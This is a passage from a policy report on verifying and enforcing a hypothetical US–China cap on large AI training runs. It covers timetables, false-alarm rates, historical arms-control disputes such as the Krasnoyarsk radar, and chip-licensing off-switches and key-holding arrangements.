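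Waiting twenty years would be far too long. Under the same assumption, the computation required would fall by a factor of about a million, to 10^20 operations, which one chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed could perform in three days. The trend probably won't continue so neatly, but Daley is clearly right that AI verification cannot wait decades for its own Group of Scientific Experts. AI may help engineers design and test the tools faster, though people would still have to install them and persuade the other side to trust them.

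The two governments would therefore do better to begin with a partial system than to wait for a complete one. They could start with declarations, chip counts and interviews, and add devices as they pass joint tests. At first they would have to accept less than a 90 per cent chance of detection within 14 days.

### A timetable for the example rule

The dates below are optimistic. They assume that work starts in January 2027 and that the other government is willing to join a year later.

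| Start | Work | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Test meters, taps and recomputation on rented chips, and publish the error rates | Engineers and their funders |
| January 2027 | Draft definitions of one training run and try them on past runs | Engineers, lawyers and a few companies |
| Mid-2027 | Set a provisional detection target and decide what data may leave a site | The home government |
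| Mid-2027 | Protect whistleblowers and require companies to keep records of chips and large jobs | The home government and legislature |
| Late 2027 | Install a trial system in one commercial data centre | The home government and the company |
| Early 2028 | Exchange devices for dismantling and let each side attack the other's designs | Both governments |
| Mid-2028 | Make trial declarations for one site in each country, and count the chips there | Both governments |
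| 2029 | Start the agreement with declarations, chip counts and interviews | Both governments, by treaty |
| 2030 to 2031 | Fit tested devices at all large sites and build jointly controlled clusters | Both governments and the companies |

The first two tasks don't require diplomats, but the next three require a mandate because they involve political choices, such as which secrets to risk exposing. Engineers would need only a provisional target to begin, as long as ministers expect to revise it.

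From 2028, each government's work depends on the other's cooperation. Neither should finish its designs before then, so that the other can help develop them. The first joint test could use a small cluster in a third country, where neither side would have to reveal a working data centre.

Engineers and negotiators could meet every six months. The engineers would report what each tool detects, misses and reveals, and the negotiators would change the target, change the rule or ask for another test. To keep research from becoming an excuse for delay, the two governments could fix a date, such as the end of 2028, for deciding whether to begin a partial agreement. If a tool wasn't ready by then, they would have to accept either more access or more risk, and they could move the date only by announcing it publicly.

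If the other government never joins, the first five tasks still have some value at home. Regulators could use the records and meters to check companies' reports under national law and, if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, combine these tools with the act's location checks. The most expensive work, fitting devices at every large site, would not have begun.

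## Judging a suspected violation and enforcing the agreement

Once meters and network taps are running at the large sites, one of them will eventually raise an alarm. Suppose that under the example rule a company starts an undeclared 29-day run on 100,000 chips. On day 7 the secretariat notices that the site's meters show far more work than its declared jobs should need.

| Step | Who acts | What they have to find out or decide | Done by |
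|---|---|---|---|
| Technical review | The secretariat's engineers | Whether a broken meter or a software update explains the reading | Day 9 |
| Request for explanation | The secretariat, the host government and the company | Whether a permitted job explains it | Day 12 |
| Report | The secretariat | How strong the remaining evidence is | Day 14 |
| Inspection | Inspectors, with escorts from the host | What the chips did | Day 23 |
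| Finding | Inspectors on the facts, governments on the verdict | Whether the host broke the agreement | Day 25 |
| Response | Political leaders | What to do about it | Before day 29 |

The first three dates are based on the earlier assumption that the secretariat needs five days to check a discrepancy and two to report it. The inspection takes eight and a half days, about as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an urgent inspection.

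The engineers' work ends with a statement such as "chips at this site performed about 5 × 10^25 operations that no declaration covers", with a margin of error. Somebody else has to decide whether that is a violation. The two governments may have counted the stages of a run differently, a company may have deceived its own government, or officials may have ordered the run. The meter readings would be the same in each case, but the right response would be very different.

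Politicians may also have to act much earlier than the table shows. When the United States checked Soviet compliance in the 1970s, intelligence agencies analysed the evidence and a working group of the National Security Council made a recommendation. The president then decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose inspectors carry out 500 inspections a year, each at a different site, and one of the sites is cheating. Their method catches a cheat 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags an honest site 1 per cent of the time. On average, they get 0.9 true alarms and 499 × 0.01 = 4.99 false ones, so

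share of alarms that are real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.99) ≈ 15%

About five in six alarms come from honest sites, because honest sites far outnumber cheating ones. Inspectors can make fewer false accusations by running a second, independent check first.

| Rule for making an accusation | Chance of catching the cheat | False accusations a year | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check is positive | 90% | 5 | 15% |
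| Two checks are both positive | 81% | 0.05 | 94% |
| At least one of two checks is positive | 99% | 10 | 9% |
| Two more sensitive checks (95% detection, 2% false alarms) are both positive | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |

Engineers can calculate these figures and may find a better combination, as in the last row. Political leaders should choose among the options, because the right choice depends on what follows an accusation. A host can tolerate five false accusations a year if each leads only to a request for more records, but if they lead to sanctions, five a year would probably end the agreement. After one positive check, acting on the alarm is worthwhile only if stopping a real violation prevents more than five and a half times the harm a false accusation causes. After two positive checks, it is worthwhile if stopping a violation prevents more than a sixteenth of that harm.

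Governments can therefore set a different rule for each step, requiring one positive check to ask a question, two to carry out an inspection, and more to impose a penalty. They should agree on these rules before any check comes back positive, so that neither can choose the rule after seeing who has been caught.

The 94 per cent figure holds only if the checks are independent. A harmless software update could disturb both a power meter and the chips' own readings. If a quarter of the honest sites that fail the first check also fail the second for the same reason, only 39 per cent of double alarms are real. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as results from recomputing the site's declared jobs.

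The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common cheating is. If cheating occurs in only one year out of ten, a single alarm has a 2 per cent chance of being real, and a double alarm 62 per cent. Nobody can measure this rate in advance, so an official who is sure the other side cheats and one who is sure it doesn't can both do the arithmetic correctly and draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

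### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. They set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where representatives of the two governments discussed suspected violations and ambiguous situations in private. The commission could also consider amendments, according to NTI. It had no neutral members, so it could settle a question only if both sides agreed.

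It handled misunderstandings fairly well. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) notes that most American complaints concerned ambiguities in the text. The two sides wrote agreed statements to deal with these, such as one on what counted as testing a system "in ABM mode".

The commission did much worse with a plain violation. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help direct a nationwide defence. In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that it violated the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet government answered that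 the radar would track spacecraft, which the treaty permitted.

Better sensors would have made little difference, since everybody could see where the radar was and which way it faced. In 1987 Soviet officials let three members of the US Congress look around the unfinished building. The visitors doubted that the radar could direct a missile defence, but their visit didn't settle whether it was an early-warning radar in a forbidden place.

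Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, points out that the Reagan administration heavily played down the commission's role from 1981 to 1985, while accusations in the press of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder. A more active commission might have helped, but it could not have made the Soviet leadership admit a violation. By the late 1980s the dispute had become a matter of "face", as an ambassador put it in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*.

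The two governments took the dispute to a higher level. On 31 August 1988, a meeting to review the treaty broke up in Geneva, and the United States declared new nuclear agreements "impossible" while the radar stood. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that the United States also considered calling the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty. Soviet leaders offered to let an international staff run the radar, then gave it to their Academy of Sciences. The United States insisted on demolition but looked for a way to make it easier to accept. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* proposed that the Soviet side reuse some of what it had built and that both governments issue a joint statement on the treaty.

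In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, James Baker, that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an early-warning radar after all. The Soviet Union had built it there for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). A month later, more than six years after the radar's discovery, he told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation".

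Arms Control Wonk attributes the change to Gorbachev, who wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons and could not get one while the radar stood. It probably also helped that several prominent American supporters of arms control had called the radar a violation, including Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials could not easily dismiss them as enemies of the agreement. Shevardnadze argued that the admission gave Moscow the right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

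Such radars "take years to build", as the United States said in an August 1988 statement (reproduced in FAS 1988). It could therefore wait, since an unfinished radar threatened nobody. But under the example rule, a six-year dispute would last about 75 times as long as the training run.

Later American and Russian treaties kept the same kind of commission. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the START I commission helped to resolve disputes. Its successor under New START did not meet after October 2021 because Russia would not attend. A commission that needs both sides' consent cannot find either side in violation over that side's objection, and either can stop its work by refusing to attend.

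### Inspectors and governors

The IAEA separates fact-finding from judgement. Its inspectors report through the director general to a Board of Governors made up of 35 governments. Wasil and colleagues explain that 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while all member states elect the other 22. The Board decides whether a state has broken its obligations. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but the Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

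Two cases from the same period show how much the Board's judgement matters. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. Iran's secret facilities became public in August 2002, and the following year inspectors documented its failures to report nuclear work. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. The first UN sanctions followed in December 2006, more than four years after the facilities became public.

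Iran had hidden much more than South Korea and had obstructed the inspectors, so the Board had technical reasons to treat the two countries differently. But Britain, France and Germany were also negotiating with Iran and did not want an early referral to spoil the talks. This was a legitimate political reason to wait, and it did not require the inspectors to change their report. If the inspectors had also been responsible for the verdict, governments would have had more reason to press them to understate what they had found.

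The arrangement would need changes for the example rule. A board with only American and Chinese members would deadlock, as the Standing Consultative Commission did. The two countries could not rely on the Security Council either, because both have a veto there. They could add a few board members from states that both trust. Alternatively, they could agree that the secretariat will send its factual findings to both capitals at the same time and let each draw its own conclusion. This second option would prevent anyone from blocking a finding, but it would leave no way to settle a disagreement.

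### Who asks for an inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre studied who carries out inspections under arms control agreements, using data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more parties, inspectors from an institution carried out the inspections in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

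By this record, the joint secretariat in the example rule would be unusual for an agreement between two states. The more typical model is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. But the figures cover only which arrangements states chose, so they can't be used to judge which worked best. Most of the two-party treaties were between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, so the pattern may exist because both sides had large inspectorates of their own.

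Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that anomalies in data on computing should automatically trigger inspections, without any state having to make an accusation. They argue that states don't request "challenge inspections" when the violator's patron is a great power.

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are powerful on paper. Any party can demand one at any site in another party's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the host cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they can then normally stay for up to 84 hours.

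No state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1997, when it took effect, and 2025. Protection by powerful allies cannot fully explain this, since nobody challenged states without such allies either. The United States has accused several parties of violations in published reports without requesting an inspection. A state that requests one has to reveal some of its intelligence and may face a challenge in return, and inspectors who arrive too late may appear to clear a guilty state. Protection by an ally better explains the case of Syria, which Russia shielded in the Security Council. Investigators had to examine Syria's use of chemical weapons by other means. The convention's parties suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, eight years after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people.

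The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, as supporters sometimes say. But the fact that a right to inspect has gone unused doesn't show whether it deters everyone or nobody believes it will be used.

An automatic trigger would remove the reluctance to accuse, but it would also send inspectors out on false alarms. With 500 single checks every two weeks and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, inspectors would visit about 130 honest sites a year and learn some of each one's secrets. A cheat could also deliberately trigger false alarms until the inspectors stopped taking them seriously. An automatic request for more data, followed by a visit if a second check also fails, would be easier to accept.

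Washington and Beijing may also be too eager to accuse each other, as Washington was with Moscow over the 150-kiloton limit. An agreed trigger could then give officials a standard that an accusation has to meet.

### Chips that stop without a licence

All these procedures leave the training run going while people talk. Engineers could instead build chips that stop by themselves. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple design:

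1. A regulator writes a small file, the licence, that names one chip and allows it a fixed amount of work, for example 10^15 clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor). The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature and the name, and checks that nobody has used this licence before.
3. It records the licence as used and counts down the cycles as it works.
4. When the count reaches zero, it stops until it receives another valid licence.

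This licence lasts just under six days at two billion cycles a second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a milder version, in which a chip without a licence keeps running at reduced capacity.

The regulator switches a chip off by withholding the licence it needs to run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner controls what reaches the chip and so could block a "stop" signal, but can't produce a licence without the regulator's key.

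Petrie estimated in 2024 that a version installed by software update could be ready within a year, because public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. A more secure version built into new chips would take two to four years. Someone with physical access to the chip might still defeat the software version, for example by tampering with the counter, though doing this to thousands of chips would be difficult.

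The chip's memory limits how fast the off-switch can work. The chip has to record each used licence in memory that nobody can rewrite, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If it can record 100 licences over a working life of five years, each one has to last about 18 days. An owner could also save up unused licences, so Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more only after receiving proof that the chip has used the old ones.

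Representative Bill Foster plans a licensing bill for 2027. According to Infobae, it would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting, so a smuggled chip could become useless. Because this would be an American law rather than an agreement with another state, legislators could choose the licensing authority without consulting anyone abroad.

### Guarantees inside the chip

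A licence of this kind only turns a chip on or off. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which could let a chip enforce detailed rules. Engineers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

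The second processor could count the operations that have gone into a model and exchange signed totals with the processors on other chips. Under the example rule, it would block any step that took an undeclared run past 10^26 operations, so nobody would have to raise an alarm or accuse anyone. The governments could change the rule by signing new software. The chip would need an update every few months to keep working, so an owner could not keep using an old rule.

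Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but expect that strong physical security and good verification software could take several years to develop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called the devices conceptual and recommended working on simpler licences in the meantime.

Even finished devices could not restrict ordinary chips, so states would still have to monitor chip factories and account for existing stocks. A company could also train several models, each below the threshold, and combine them into one system, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than a single large model.

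Each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest extensively testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a factory had secretly included 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. They would usually miss a small batch, but a hidden run of 10^26 operations would need thousands of compromised devices.

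### Who holds the keys

Two states that adopt licences have to decide whose signature a chip needs. For a chip in China, the options would work as follows.

| Signatures needed | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|
| China's | China keeps the chip running, so the licence enforces nothing against the state |
| China's or America's | The same, since China can always sign |
| China's and America's | Washington can switch the chip off, and Beijing can do the same to American chips |
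| Any two from China, America and the secretariat | The secretariat decides |

Engineers can build any of these, but no choice of cryptography removes the dilemma. A licence restrains a state only if someone else can refuse to sign it. Aarne and Petrie see some value in the third option, because it would let the weaker side slow the stronger one down or bargain for access to its technology. They suggest requiring every major state to sign changes to the rules, but letting a majority extend the existing rules so that one state cannot coerce the others by refusing to sign. With only two states, a majority means both, so either could still block an extension.

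China has already shown that it distrusts a foreign off-switch. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. American officials would probably be as wary of a Chinese key that could shut down data centres in Virginia. Either government would fear that the other might use the key during a crisis over Taiwan, or that someone might steal it.

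A false alarm would also do more harm if it triggered an off-switch than if it led to a letter of complaint. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, closing a site with 100,000 chips during an inspection of eight and a half days costs about $41 million, and customers who depend on the site lose their service. To limit the damage, Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent list of work that a chip may do without a licence, such as running approved finished models or working in a small cluster. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic software while training at the site stopped. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the list later, because owners could refuse the update.

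Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that provides only for verification would probably be more stable than one with built-in enforcement. If one side cheats on a verification-only agreement, the other can restart its own training at once. With built-in enforcement, a state that had secretly found a way to unlock its chips could race ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. This is a strong argument against giving up control of a whole country's chips.

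A narrower use of chip licensing looks more acceptable. If a government reports that 5,000 chips are missing, its rival may suspect that they are in a secret data centre. Both governments could then refuse to license those chips, which would not harm an honest owner.

### Stopping a run before day 29

The secretariat's report reaches the other government on day 14, so 15 days remain.

| Response | Who decides | How soon it works | Effect on the run |
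|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the company | Host government | Hours | Stops it, unless the government is the cheat |
| Extra inspections and records | Secretariat, under agreed rules | Days | Exposes it but does not stop it |
| No new licences | The key holders | When the current licence runs out | Stops it on licensed chips |
| Suspending its own obligations | The other government | At once | None, but the other state can start its own run |
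| Loss of market access, sanctions | The other government, sometimes its legislature | Weeks to years | None directly |

If the key holders agree on day 14 to withhold licences, chips with six-day licences stop by day 20, but some chips with 18-day licences could run until day 32, three days after training has finished. Negotiators who want to use licences to stop a training run therefore need to consider even a few spare bits of memory.

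Most political responses are too slow to interrupt a training run, though a government that expects them may decide not to start one. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as more intrusive inspections and then suspended market access. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans for their stricter agreement, and would have states disrupt dangerous development if necessary. Sabotage might work within days, but if the alarm were false, it would be an attack on a country that had complied.

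Governments can make a penalty more certain by agreeing that it will take effect unless they vote to stop it. Under the Iran deal of 2015, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could use its veto to block that vote but not to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the step as invalid. The 30-day wait is still one day longer than the training run.

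For the example rule, the two governments could agree on a temporary measure that does not require a verdict. When two independent checks are positive, the host has to pause the suspected job until the inspection ends. If the job turns out to be permitted, the company resumes from a saved copy and a joint fund pays for the lost time, up to $41 million for the largest site. Refusing to pause is itself a breach, and is far easier to establish than what 100,000 chips were computing. If the host refuses, the other state may suspend its own obligations the next day.

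The pause would have to begin on about day 14 to be of much use. After day 29 the other state could demand that the host delete the model, but nobody could prove that every copy was gone. That state might do better to demand secure access to the model, or the right to train one of the same size without the usual notice.
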